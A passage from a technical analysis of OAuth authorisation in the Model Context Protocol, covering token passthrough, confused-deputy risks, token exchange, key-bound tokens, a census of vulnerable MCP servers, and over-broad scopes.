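This attack fits Hardy's story better than passthrough does. The server has permission to reach the user's files, the attacker doesn't, and the attacker's request leads the server to use that permission. The server doesn't have to forward any client's token, and the attacker ends up with a token issued for the right server, so neither the passthrough ban nor the audience check would stop the attack. A server that obeys the ban by becoming an OAuth client at the storage provider might meet the first condition for the attack, but a server that only forwards tokens and has no client ID of its own there wouldn't.

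The remedy is for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to show its own consent page before it redirects the browser. MCP's security guidance requires this page to show the client's name, the upstream permissions it requests, and the address that will receive the reply. The server must record approvals separately for each user and client. It must also set the cookie that tracks the sign-in only after the user approves; otherwise, a crafted link could skip the page.

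*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 MCP threats, follows the official terminology. Its entry "Privilege Escalation & Confused Deputy" covers proxies that attackers exploit to bypass consent for individual clients. A developer who looks up "confused deputy" in either document could fix the consent page and leave token forwarding in place.

The conditions for this attack are common. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) had a second authorisation step with an outside service, typically under a pre-registered client ID. All 119 supported automatic registration because the researchers selected only servers that did. They found flaws in how 96.6% of these servers handled registration. They did not count how many servers met all four conditions.

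### The dispute over proxies and gateways

#### A thin proxy adds no authority

The rmcp-openapi-server developers acknowledge that their tool breaks the rule, but argue that it only passes on requests. They say that the upstream API sees the real user, applies its existing permissions and needs no special support, and that the tool stores no passwords or tokens.

They also see problems with each alternative:

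| Alternative | Problem raised in the discussion |
|---|---|
| One service account for everyone | The API can't tell users apart, so they may reach data they shouldn't, and they all share one rate limit |
| Stored credentials for each user | The server has to obtain, protect and refresh them |
| Delegated tokens | Most APIs don't support token exchange, and it needs a trust relationship set up in advance |
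| A second sign-in when needed | Users face another consent step, and the server has to store refresh tokens |

The discussion includes a proposal to let operators choose between passthrough, a service account and a full OAuth client, with a warning in passthrough mode. It also raises the question of whether the specification should treat proxies that only forward requests differently from servers that process them. The July 2026 text does not distinguish between the two.

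The developers have a good case that their tool gives an honest caller no extra authority. The best reply is that an exception for proxies would help dishonest servers, which the guidance's four reasons don't mention. If clients routinely send storage tokens to MCP servers, a malicious server can collect them just by describing itself as a thin proxy. The client can't see whether a server keeps a copy of the tokens it forwards. Exceptions for proxies would therefore undo the audience rule's protection against counterfeit servers.

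#### One company runs both services

In *Any roadmap to support authorization headers soon?*, a thread on Apollo's forum, users asked for token forwarding, and one of them built a modified version of the server that did it. The maintainers decided against the feature, citing the MCP guidance. One user objected that Apollo's best-practice page explained the ban but not how to use the server with the tokens that real services expect. Others said they couldn't move forward with their projects.

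Apollo GraphQL's product now forwards tokens by default. The company explains that many companies' APIs read the original `Authorization` header to identify the user or select the right customer's data, and that the MCP specification gives little guidance on how to pass this information on. Apollo acknowledges the risk of a confused deputy and of tokens being used at the wrong service.

If one company runs the MCP server, the API and the authorisation server, misplaced trust between them is less likely, and the company can change all three. But a single token still works at both the MCP server and the API. LiteLLM's documentation recommends token exchange if an operator would otherwise have to widen a token's audience for the upstream server to accept it.

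An operator can sometimes avoid forwarding the token by building the MCP server into the API. A participant in the Apollo thread said that Grafbase, a competing product, does this. Its gateway acts as the MCP server and checks the token itself, so the token does not pass to a separate component at that point. This seems to comply with the rule if the gateway is the token's audience. But the gateway also has rules for forwarding headers to the services behind it. If those rules include the `Authorization` header, the gateway forwards the caller's token to those services, and the same problem arises there.

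#### The user supplied the key on purpose

Many MCP servers take an upstream credential from the user. The blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives three official examples. The Grafana and GitHub servers read a token from an environment variable, and the Stripe server takes a secret key on the command line. Each running copy therefore acts for one identity. Peteski22 thinks developers have sensible reasons for choosing this design: the guidance forbids passthrough, there is no standard way to pass a user's identity upstream, and the alternative is to implement OAuth in every server.

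None of these three setups breaks the forwarding rule, because the MCP client sends no token and the user chose to give that key to the program.

The rule is less clear for a remote server that receives such a key with each request. Envoy AI Gateway's *Multi User MCP Header Forwarding* describes this as its simplest "production-ready" setup. Each engineer already has a personal access token for a service such as Atlassian, and the gateway sends it in a custom header only to that service's MCP server. The user intends the token for a specific destination, which addresses much of the concern about consent. But a personal access token usually has no audience claim that the receiving server can check, so safety depends on the gateway routing it correctly.

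LiteLLM's *Two Week Stability Update* lists past bugs that sent tokens to the wrong upstream server or let requests skip the gateway's normal checks. The software had inferred which sign-in method to use from the configured credentials, and it sent something even when the right method was unclear.

#### Gateways forward headers by design

A gateway routes requests to other servers, and the token it forwards may have been issued for the server that receives it. In both of LiteLLM's forwarding modes, the client signs in with the upstream MCP server's authorisation server and gets a token for that MCP server. The gateway forwards the token without reading it. The upstream server checks the token's audience and scopes, and should reject a token meant for something else.

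The gateway still breaks the rule as written, because it speaks MCP to the client and accepts a token that names another server. But the token ends up at the service it was issued for and can't be used elsewhere, which is the main purpose of the audience rule. This is the most defensible form of passthrough, provided the upstream server does its checks and the user knows the gateway can read the token.

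A client can list the tools of several MCP servers with one request to the LiteLLM gateway, but that request has only one general `Authorization` header. In its forwarding modes, LiteLLM won't send that header to a server if another server in the group would also use it, so the client has to supply a separate header for each.

Forwarding also rules out a defence against token theft. Some tokens work only for a client that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. A gateway can't provide that proof on the client's behalf, so the upstream server will reject the request. Operators who want passthrough therefore have to keep using plain bearer tokens.

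Other gateways replace the client's credential. In one arrangement Kumar and colleagues describe, the gateway keeps the user's token and gives the client only an opaque session handle. In another, an automated agent presents its own machine credential, and the gateway adds an API key that an administrator had stored. The system is in production in front of dozens of MCP servers, so large companies can work without giving upstream credentials to clients. The drawback is that a central service holds or can obtain credentials for all the upstream systems.

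Configuration names can mislead anyone who checks a gateway for token passthrough. Kong's gateway, for example, can exchange the client's token for a different one only if an operator sets `passthrough_credentials` to `true`, according to its *AI MCP OAuth2* documentation. The setting alone therefore doesn't show that the original token reaches the upstream server.

### How common it is

The best available count is Kraishan's census of September 2026. Kraishan started with all 21,643 servers that were in the public MCP registry in August and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A program then searched the code for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. The pattern for token passthrough was a credential that came from the caller and went into the `Authorization` header of an outgoing request.

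Kraishan checked a sample of the results by hand to measure precision, the share of flagged cases that were real. Multiplying the raw rate by the precision gives the corrected rate:

| | Token passthrough | Over-broad authority |
|---|---|---|
| Servers flagged | 98 | 127 |
| Raw rate | 0.68% | 0.88% |
| Real cases in the sample | 33 of 42 (0.79) | 10 of 42 (0.24) |
| Corrected rate | 0.54% | 0.21% |

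The corrected rates correspond to about 77 servers with token passthrough and 30 with over-broad authority. Passthrough is easier to detect because it leaves a recognisable trace in the code. A text search can't determine whether a wildcard scope is dangerous, because that depends on how the server uses it.

No server had both weaknesses. Kraishan takes this as a sign that they are separate kinds of failure. They may well be, but this result is weak evidence for it. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of servers with both would be about 0.9 (98 × 127 ÷ 14,353), so finding none is unsurprising.

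Among remote servers, 2.09% were flagged for at least one of the two weaknesses, compared with 1.25% of locally installed ones. These raw rates include many false alarms for over-broad authority, so the true difference could be larger or smaller. Kraishan points out that passthrough matters more on a remote server because the user's token is on a machine the user doesn't control.

The corrected rate for passthrough, 0.54%, is probably too low. Kraishan also read 120 files the program had not flagged and found two real cases of token passthrough (1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 5.9%). If those files were typical of the 248,817 the program scanned, even the low end of that interval would mean more than 1,200 files with missed cases. Two cases are too few to support an estimate, but they are a good reason to treat the corrected rate as a minimum.

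The scan also missed some groups of servers. A third of the servers in the registry had no code to examine, and private company servers may not be in the registry at all. The program read only Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and configuration files, so it would not detect forwarding in Rust or Go code. It read at most 40 files from each repository. The median server in the census had one star on GitHub, while a closed, hosted server with thousands of users could forward every token it receives without being counted.

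A missing audience check is even harder to find this way. The program can recognise a line that forwards a token, but a missing check leaves no line to recognise, and a check that seems missing might be in a shared library or a gateway in front of the server. The census therefore measures forwarding, but not how many servers accept tokens issued for other services. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches and tokens forwarded without proper verification among its security faults, but its description of the category gives no rate for either.

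The 0.54% is also a share of all scanned servers, including many local and unauthenticated ones that never receive a token from a client. The rate of passthrough must be higher among servers that both receive a client's token and call an upstream API, but the census doesn't report how many of these there are.

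## Using a separate token for each service

An MCP server that complies with the ban on passthrough needs its own credential for the upstream API. The Model Context Protocol rules let the server act as an OAuth client to that API. The file server in the running example is therefore both a resource server that checks the agent's tokens and a client that requests tokens from the storage provider.

Servers get the upstream credential in four main ways:

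| Method | Whose authority the server uses | What the upstream log shows | What an attacker gains by taking over the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second consent | The user's, as the user approved it | The user and the MCP server | Stored tokens for every user who has connected |
| Token exchange | The user's, within the authorisation server's policy | The user, and the MCP server if the token names it | The power to exchange the tokens of current users |
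| Company identity provider (ID-JAG) | The user's, within an administrator's policy | The user and the MCP server | The users' sign-in credentials that the server holds, and the upstream tokens these can obtain |
| Service identity | The server's own | Only the MCP server | Everything the service account can do |

### A second consent from the user

The storage provider already lets other applications request access through OAuth, and the MCP server can do the same. Reaching the user is awkward because a remote server communicates with the user only through the client, which must never receive the provider's tokens.

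When peteski22 criticised MCP's handling of authentication on 17 November 2025, the published specification had no standard way to do this. The revision of 25 November added one, called URL mode elicitation, in which a server asks the client to open a web page for the user. In the procedure that Model Context Protocol describes, a user's first request to open a contract would go like this:

1. The client calls the tool with its usual token. The server has no storage token for `user-4821`, so it replies with the address of a page on its own site, such as `https://mcp.example.com/connect`.
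2. The client shows the user the full address and asks permission to open it. The client must not fetch the page beforehand.
3. The browser opens the page. The server checks that the person signed in there is `user-4821`, then redirects the browser to the storage provider.
4. The user signs in at the provider and approves read access for the MCP server.
5. The provider sends the browser back with a code. The server exchanges the code for an access token, and perhaps a refresh token, and stores them under `user-4821`.
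6. The client repeats the tool call, and the server fetches the contract with the stored token.

The identity check in step 3 prevents a phishing attack. Suppose an attacker with an account on the same server starts this procedure and sends the link to a colleague. The colleague sees genuine pages from the company and the provider, and approves access. Without the check, the server would store the colleague's token under the attacker's account, and the attacker's agent could read the colleague's files.

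If the upstream API accepts only API keys, the page can show a form where the user pastes one. The specification forbids servers from asking for keys through the client's own forms, because the client could log the keys.

"Third-party OAuth solved (and more!)", the subtitle of the 2026 talk *URL Elicitation deep dive* by Barbettini, an engineer at Arcade.dev, fairly describes the protocol's part of the problem. But Vercel's *MCP elicitation form vs URL mode* notes that a server can use URL mode only with clients that support it. Users also face another consent page for each upstream service, and the provider can't use its log to distinguish between two agents that connect through the same MCP server.

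### Exchanging the client's token

Token exchange avoids the second consent page. The MCP server sends the client's token to the authorisation server and gets back a different token for the upstream API. Developers often call this on-behalf-of access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines the request and the reply. The client's token goes back to the server that issued it and never reaches the upstream API, so the exchange isn't passthrough.

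For the running example, suppose that the storage provider accepts tokens from the company's authorisation server, `https://auth.example.com`. At 09:20 the agent calls the file-opening tool. The MCP server checks the agent's token, then authenticates itself to the authorisation server and sends these parameters:

```
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the token that the agent sent)
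subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
actor_token        = (a token that identifies the MCP server)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
resource           = https://api.storage.example
scope              = objects:read
```

The actor is the party acting for the subject, in this case the MCP server. If the authorisation server allows the exchange, the two tokens compare as follows:

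| Claim | Token from the agent | Token for the storage API |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://auth.example.com` | `https://auth.example.com` |
| `sub` | `user-4821` | `user-4821` |
| `client_id` | `https://agent.example.org/client.json` | `company-file-server` |
| `aud` | `https://mcp.example.com` | `https://api.storage.example` |
| `scope` | `files:read` | `objects:read` |
| `act` | (none) | `{"sub": "https://mcp.example.com"}` |
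| `iat` | 1785747600 (09:00) | 1785748800 (09:20) |
| `exp` | 1785751200 (10:00) | 1785749100 (09:25) |

The user stays the same, but the audience changes to the storage API. The `act` claim records the MCP server as the actor, so the storage provider can log that the file server opened the contract for `user-4821`. Jones and colleagues call this delegation.

The actor token is optional. Without it, the exchange is what the standard calls impersonation. The new token has no `act` claim, and the storage API treats the request as the user's own. Token exchange alone therefore doesn't provide the clearer audit trail promised in the MCP guidance. A company that wants that audit trail has to configure delegation.

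The authorisation server also has to decide who may exchange which tokens. If it doesn't require the requester to authenticate, a thief can exchange one stolen token for tokens for other services. The authorisation server can add a `may_act` claim to the agent's token, naming the one party that may act for the user, in this case the file server.

A token exchange doesn't normally return a refresh token, so the file server doesn't need to keep long-lived credentials for absent users. An attacker who controls the server can still exchange each token that arrives. The standard also doesn't link the storage token to the token exchanged for it, so if the user revokes the agent's access at 09:21, the storage token may still work until 09:25.

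Token exchange also needs a current token from the user, which is a problem for work that continues after the user has left. *Federated Authentication Architecture for Offline Access* (2025), by the developer cbcoutinho, gives this as a reason for abandoning an earlier design based on exchange, because background jobs had to reach users' data while those users were offline.

### Authority from the company's identity provider

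Employees at many companies sign in to all their applications through an identity provider such as Okta. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how that provider can also approve one application's access to another. The provider issues a signed statement called an ID-JAG, which the requesting application trades for an access token.

MCP uses this for the connection between client and server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional extension, the steps are:

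1. The user signs in to the agent application through the identity provider, and the client keeps the resulting ID token.
2. The client sends the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the administrator's policy and returns an ID-JAG. In the example from Parecki and colleagues, it is valid for five minutes.
4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorisation server, which checks that the statement names it as the sole audience and that the client is the one named in it. It then issues an ordinary access token, possibly with fewer scopes.

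The user sees no consent page for the MCP server. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each employee to consent is "the wrong model" because administrators should manage access to outside applications centrally. This is reasonable for company data, which an employee may have no right to share anyway. But without a consent page, users lose their only chance to see what the agent is about to receive, and an administrator who approves a broad scope approves it for everyone the policy covers.

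According to the extension's documentation, revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. This should stop new grants, but an access token that a client already holds may remain valid. In the example from Parecki and colleagues, the access token is valid for 24 hours. Unless the revocation also reaches the MCP server's authorisation server, a dismissed employee's agent could keep using the server until the next day.

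This method has the clearest record of adoption among those here. According to WorkOS, the extension became stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork. Services that accept it include Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear.

All of this concerns the connection from client to MCP server. The server's connection to the upstream API still needs its own token. The server can't reuse the client's ID token to get one, because the identity provider must check that an ID token was issued to the application presenting it. The file server could use an ID-JAG for the storage provider only if the user had also signed in to the file server through the same identity provider, and the storage provider trusted that identity provider too. The server would then have to keep the user's sign-in credential, usually a refresh token,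 to renew access without another sign-in.

### The server's own identity

With a service identity, the MCP server signs in to the upstream API as itself. Grafana's official MCP server, one of peteski22's examples, can run this way with a service account token in its configuration. The operator sets this up once, and the upstream API doesn't need any information about individual users.

This suits data that belongs to no particular user, such as a public timetable. It is riskier for the file server, which becomes a confused deputy if its check on what `user-4821` may open has a bug. The storage provider could not notice, because its log would show only the service account. An investigator would need the MCP server's own log to find out who made the request, and an attacker who had taken over the server could alter that log.

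A server can comply with the passthrough ban by using a service identity or by getting a second consent from the user. The service identity puts every user's files behind one credential, so compliance with the ban is a poor guide to how much damage a compromised server could do.

### How the Nextcloud server moved away from passthrough

Nextcloud is open-source software for storing files, notes and calendars. An independent MCP server for it used to pass clients' tokens to Nextcloud by default, and its developers decided to stop in November 2025. Their design record, Nextcloud MCP Server's *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* (2025), describes the old behaviour as a critical vulnerability. The developers removed the old mode without a transition period, which was acceptable because the OAuth feature was still experimental.

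Two modes replaced it. In the opt-in mode, the server accepts a token issued only for itself and exchanges it for one whose audience is Nextcloud. The exchange had to go in a separate layer because the token-checking component in MCP's Python SDK can't return a different token.

The developers expected a new exchange to take 50 to 100 milliseconds and a typical language model response to take 2 to 10 seconds, so one exchange would add at most about 5% to the response time. The server also keeps each exchanged token for up to five minutes to avoid repeating the request. Delay is therefore probably a weak argument against token exchange for agents, although these figures were estimates and the developers had not yet added performance benchmarks to the automated tests.

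In the default mode, the client's token names both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences, and the MCP server forwards it to Nextcloud. The developers claim this fully complies with the MCP guidance because each service checks for its own name in the token. That check satisfies the rule on accepting tokens, but the server breaks a separate rule by forwarding the token, and a stolen token works at both services.

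The project's documents are inconsistent about what to call this. cbcoutinho's code comments in *unified_verifier.py* state that no passthrough is allowed, but the project notes in Nextcloud MCP Server's *CLAUDE.md* call the default mode "pass-through" and describe it as simple and stateless. The next design record, *Progressive Consent via URL Elicitation (SEP-1036)* (2025), also includes a mode in which the server passes the client's token to Nextcloud.

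Later versions also have a mode that uses stored grants. The notes for *nextcloud-mcp-server v0.168.0* describe a fix to this mode, in which the scopes in the client's token had determined which tools the client could see but not always which ones it could call. This mistake is easy to make with separate tokens because the upstream API receives only the server's stored credential, which works whatever the client's token allows. The MCP server therefore has to enforce the client's scopes itself.

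### Tokens that stop working when forwarded

A key-bound token can prevent forwarding even if the upstream API doesn't check the token's audience, because the sender must prove it holds a specific cryptographic key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines one method. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the client sends a short proof, signed with the private key, that includes the HTTP method, the destination address, the time and a hash of the token.

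Suppose the file server forwards such a token to the storage API. The only proof the server has is for `https://mcp.example.com`, which doesn't match the storage API's address. It can't sign a new proof because the private key is on the user's device, so the storage API will refuse the request.

Mutual TLS has a similar effect. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate, and the client has to use that certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The MCP server connects upstream with a different certificate, so the upstream service rejects the forwarded token. Browser-based applications have trouble with client certificates, so DPoP is more practical for many agents.

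Both methods depend on the upstream API to enforce them. An API that doesn't support DPoP may ignore the fingerprint and treat the token as an ordinary bearer token. Key binding also works with separate tokens, since the authorisation server can bind the upstream token to the MCP server's own key. A thief who copies the server's token store then can't use the tokens without also getting the key or controlling the server while it is running.

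Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for key-bound tokens seems thin. The protocol's advice on token theft doesn't mention key binding. In February 2026, nypdmax proposed adding optional DPoP support to the official Python development kit (*feat(auth): add unified auth protocol discovery and optional DPoP support*). A server operator can't require key-bound tokens until the clients and the authorisation server support them.

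### Where separate tokens fall short

The most serious objection to storing upstream tokens is that it makes the server a "honey pot" for attackers. This is true of the second-consent method, and a single service account can be worse. Token exchange largely avoids the problem because the server needs to keep only short-lived tokens. Some component must hold a lasting credential, however, if work has to continue while users are away. The operator can reduce the damage from a breach by requesting read-only access where that is enough, storing credentials apart from the program that runs the tools, and deleting the credentials of users who have stopped using the agent.

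Critics of the ban also say that most APIs don't support token exchange. The API only has to accept tokens from an authorisation server that supports it, but this makes little practical difference for a third-party service, because the storage provider still has to trust the company's authorisation server or offer exchange at its own. Otherwise, the MCP server needs a second consent or a pasted API key.

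MCP doesn't standardise on-behalf-of token exchange between a server and an upstream API. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) cited an open request for it in the protocol's public issue tracker and said companies were improvising in the meantime. A company can build the exchange from RFC 8693 today, as the Nextcloud developers did, but it has to agree on the details with each upstream service.

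A further weakness is the loss of the earlier links in the chain. In the worked exchange, the agent's `client_id` disappears from the outgoing token, so the storage provider knows about the user and the file server but not the agent. The authorisation server can preserve it by nesting one actor inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example.org/client.json" }
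}
```

The outer entry names the current actor, and the inner entry names the one before it. The inner entry helps an investigator, but Jones and colleagues forbid services from using earlier actors in access decisions. If the storage provider learned that this agent application was compromised, it couldn't use the inner entry to refuse the request. The authorisation server would have to refuse the exchange instead.

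ID-JAG (Parecki et al.) leaves even more unspecified. It allows an `act` claim but sets no rules for how an identity provider should process an actor token or whether the resulting grant should name the actor.

### Delegation that narrows at each step

A separate token can also give the MCP server more power than the agent has. Suppose the agent's token allows only `files:read`, but the server requests `objects:write` in the exchange. If the authorisation server grants it, a compromised file server can delete the user's files, although the user approved only reading. RFC 8693 says that the new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, but doesn't require this. Nextcloud's exchange mode requests no particular scopes, because Nextcloud doesn't enforce them.

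Attenuated delegation would rule this out. Let R₁ be the set of operations that the agent's token allows, R₂ the set that the MCP server's upstream token allows, and so on along the chain. Delegation is attenuated if each set is contained in the one before it:

R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ R₃ ⊇ …

The rule is difficult to check because each service defines its own scopes. An authorisation server can't determine from the names whether `objects:read` at the storage provider allows more than `files:read` at the MCP server. The first might cover every file in the company's account, while the second covers only files that the user can open. Someone therefore has to write down which upstream operations each tool needs.

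The problem grows when agents delegate to other agents, for example through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A planning agent may hand a task to a research agent, which calls an MCP server, which calls an upstream API. If each of the three handovers grants a little more access than it should, the last token may permit actions that the user never considered.

One proposal would at least make such chains easier to read. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards let services represent actors inconsistently, so companies must rely on their own conventions. In the proposed profile, `client_id` identifies the registered application, `sub` the person or entity that gave permission, and `act.sub` the actor using that permission. These can all differ when one application runs many agents. The profile also applies existing key-binding methods across several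 token types and adds a field that classifies the actor, so a storage provider could set stricter rules for AI agents than for people. But identifying the actor doesn't by itself reduce what the actor may do. The proposal was an individual's first draft, dated 30 April 2026, and had not become a standard.

ID-JAG, which is in use, lets the identity provider grant only part of what the client requests and lets the receiving authorisation server reduce that further. Both reductions depend on local policy and apply to a single connection. When the MCP server then calls an upstream API, nothing in the grant limits the new token to what the agent was allowed.

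A different approach builds the restriction into the token format. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let any holder add a condition such as "read only" or "expires in five minutes" without contacting the issuer. Recipients can't remove the condition without invalidating the token's cryptographic signature. An agent could narrow a token this way before handing it to another agent. MCP leaves the token format open, so an authorisation server could issue macaroons, but every service that receives one would have to understand its conditions. Neither MCP nor OAuth token exchange requires such a format, so for now, whether rights narrow at each step depends on how companies configure their authorisation servers.

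## Wildcard and omnibus scopes

An MCP server can check every token's audience and use separate upstream credentials, and its clients can still have far more power than their tasks need. Scopes are supposed to prevent this, but the company that defines them can make them too broad in several ways:

| Kind of scope | Example at the file server | Tools it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Omnibus: one name for everything | `full-access` | All 12 |
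| Wildcard: a pattern that matches several permissions | `files:*` | The five file tools, plus any added later |
| Bundled: unrelated permissions under one name | `assistant`, which combines `files:read`, `calendar:write` and `mail:send` | Five, for three different purposes |

Requesting too many narrow scopes is a different problem from requesting one broad scope. A client that requests all six of the file server's scopes gets the same 12 tools as it would with `full-access`. But the consent page can list the six permissions, the authorisation server can grant some and refuse others, and the token won't cover a seventh that the company introduces next month. If the company instead uses wildcards and adds a tool that publishes files on the web, with the scope `files:publish`, every existing `files:*` token covers it, although no user agreed to that. Model Context Protocol's security guidance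 lists silent changes to a scope's meaning as a mistake, and a wildcard's meaning changes silently whenever the company adds a matching scope.

The remedies also differ, because a client can remove unneeded scopes from its request on its own, but only the service that defines an omnibus scope can split it into narrower ones.

### How a client comes to request everything

The Model Context Protocol specification gives clients two places to look for the scopes in their first request. A client should use the `scope` value in the server's 401 reply if there is one. Otherwise it should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's public metadata. If the server has no such list, the client should leave out the `scope` parameter. For the file server, the possible results are:

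| Scope named in the 401 reply | `scopes_supported` | Client requests | Tools after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| `files:read` | All six scopes | `files:read` | 3 |
| None | `files:read` | `files:read` | 3 |
| None | All six scopes | All six scopes | 12 |
| None | No list | No particular scope | Up to the authorisation server |

In the third case, a user who wants a summary of one contract has to approve an agent that can remove colleagues' accounts. The client has followed the specification, and the server hasn't broken a mandatory requirement, because naming a scope in the 401 reply is only a SHOULD. The security guidance's example of a dangerous stolen token also starts with a server that lists every scope and a client that requests them all.

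A bug report in the public tracker of GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, describes a variant of this problem. When a user tried to connect Claude to GitLab's MCP server, the client requested 25 scopes, including `api`, `sudo`, `admin_mode` and the wildcard `user:*`. GitLab's authorisation server rejected the request, so the client got no excess access, but the user couldn't connect.

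GitLab's *Add scopes_supported to Protected Resource Metadata* attributes the error to the MCP server's missing `scopes_supported` list. Without that list, clients such as Cursor used the field of the same name in the authorisation server's metadata, which lists every scope that server can grant for any GitLab service. This fallback isn't in the MCP specification. GitLab fixed the problem by publishing a list with a single entry, `mcp`, and giving automatically registered clients only that scope. Connections worked again in January 2026, but a later report to GitLab describes the same error and suggests that some clients may have gone back to the longer list.

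Clients also differ in how many of a server's advertised scopes they request. In *Advertised Connected Apps scopes are not valid*, a post on the forum of the sign-in company Stytch, a developer reports that Claude requested all six advertised scopes, including `full_access`, and that there seemed to be no way to make it request fewer. *Cursor Cloud Agents bug in OAuth scope handling* reports that, as of May 2026, Cursor's cloud agents requested no scopes from a server that advertised six, while the desktop version worked as expected.

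### Why the fallback needs a short list

The security guidance defends the fallback by saying that MCP clients are general-purpose and "typically lack domain-specific knowledge" about which scopes to choose. If the client requests every scope, the authorisation server and the user can decide what to grant. Yet the same guidance lists publishing all possible scopes in `scopes_supported` as a common mistake.

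These positions are compatible if the list is short. The MCP specification says that `scopes_supported` should contain only the minimum scopes for basic functionality. If it does, the fallback requests a few low-risk permissions. But *RFC 9728*, the IETF standard that defines the field, describes it as the list of scopes that a server's operator chooses to disclose, and clients are not meant to request all of them. A developer who reads only that standard could reasonably publish all six of the file server's scopes, and an MCP client would then request all six.

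The client is a poor judge of which scopes it will need. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) makes a similar point about MCP applications, which are hard to set suitable limits for in advance because, unlike mobile apps, they have no well-defined use. But the server's developer knows which scope each tool needs and can name it in the 401 reply. If the client's first request is only for a list of tools, the server can name a low-risk starting scope.

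The claim that users will choose suitable permissions is weaker, because it assumes that the consent page lets them decline some of the requested permissions. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez report in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* that users of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, could only approve or refuse the whole request until the company changed its consent page in August 2026.

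### Coarse platforms and early bundling

Some developers can't request less access because the platform offers nothing narrower. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) examined 62 apps from Google's Workspace Marketplace by installing each one and comparing the access it requested with what its description suggested it needed. It found that 50 of the apps (81%) requested more than necessary. One of the paper's examples is a feature that extracts travel plans from flight confirmations, which has to request access to all of a user's email because Gmail has no narrower option that would work.

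The 81% is not a reliable estimate for all apps, since the researchers chose their sample for variety and had to infer each app's needs without its source code. They also didn't study MCP servers, but an MCP server that connects to Gmail has the same limited choice of permissions. It can still offer its own clients a narrow scope such as `travel:read` and filter the mail itself, although its upstream token remains broad.

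Bundling is the developer's choice. A developer who expects an agent to send mail eventually might include `mail:send` in the first request to avoid a second prompt. The security guidance lists this as a mistake when the privileges are unrelated, but gives no figures on how often it happens. Requests also tend to grow as a product ages. Shen and colleagues describe MCP servers that request more scopes for new features and never drop any when features are removed, though they present this as a typical example and don't measure it.

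### Refusing a request or clicking through it

The guidance says that users decline dialogs with excessive scopes, which it calls "consent abandonment", but it cites no evidence. The survey by Li and colleagues supports part of the claim. They showed 100 people in the United States permission requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. For each app, participants saw either the usual broad request or a narrower one, and rated how likely they were to grant it.

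In each of the three cases, more than 40% of participants were unlikely to grant the broad request. For Zoom, the share fell from 42.5% to 12.0% with the narrower request, a reduction of 72%. The reductions for Uber and Notability were 56% and 78%. Participants' comments suggest why; one would have let Uber read a separate folder of travel messages, but not a mailbox containing confidential material.

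Participants in this paid survey only said what they would do, and the researchers were testing their own system. Each broad request asked for full access to one kind of data, so the survey doesn't show that people would refuse a list of 25 narrow permissions. A developer who worried only about refusals might prefer `full-access`, because it takes up one line on the consent page. At least 91% of participants understood how much access the broad requests gave, but a name like `mcp` or `full-access` may be less clear.

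Users may also approve requests without reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) calls it "consent erosion" when users choose "Always Allow" or habitually click "Allow Once" without checking what they are allowing. If this is the more common response, developers lose few users by making over-broad requests, and the consent page gives those users little protection. Figures from real sign-ins would help settle this. Vargas and colleagues report more than a million authorisations for third-party apps on Cloudflare since June, but not how many requests users refused.

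### Records that don't show what the user wanted

The guidance also cites "audit noise", meaning that a single omnibus scope hides the user's intent for each operation. Suppose an agent deletes a contract and the user says they never wanted it to change any files. If the token has the scope `full-access`, the authorisation record shows only that the user once approved everything. If the user had approved `files:write` in a separate request, the record would show that they were asked specifically about changing files.

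Narrow scopes help investigators, but less than the guidance implies. A server can log the tool, inputs and time of every call whatever the token's scopes are, so investigators can still find out what the agent did. If a user approves six narrow scopes with one click, investigators also learn little more about the user's intent than they would from one omnibus scope. The guidance doesn't mention any investigation that an omnibus scope hindered.

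*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that a system needs to establish whose authority an agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. A system cannot determine any of these from a scope name alone.

### Over-requesting that nobody measures

The guidance also warns of "scope inflation blindness", in which over-broad requests start to seem normal because nobody measures them. This is plausible, but the guidance gives no evidence that measuring requests makes them narrower.

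Researchers have few measurements for MCP either. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine types of flaw, none of which concerns the breadth of scopes, and most of the cases of over-broad authority flagged in the September census were false alarms. GitLab's over-long requests were noticed because they failed, and requests that succeed are easier to miss. In an issue on Drupal (2026), a system for managing websites, a user reports that an MCP client signed in with all the scopes it had requested, and asks for a setting to limit them.

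An operator could start with a simple measure. Let G be the set of scopes a client has and U the set it used in the past 30 days:

unused share = |G \ U| ÷ |G|

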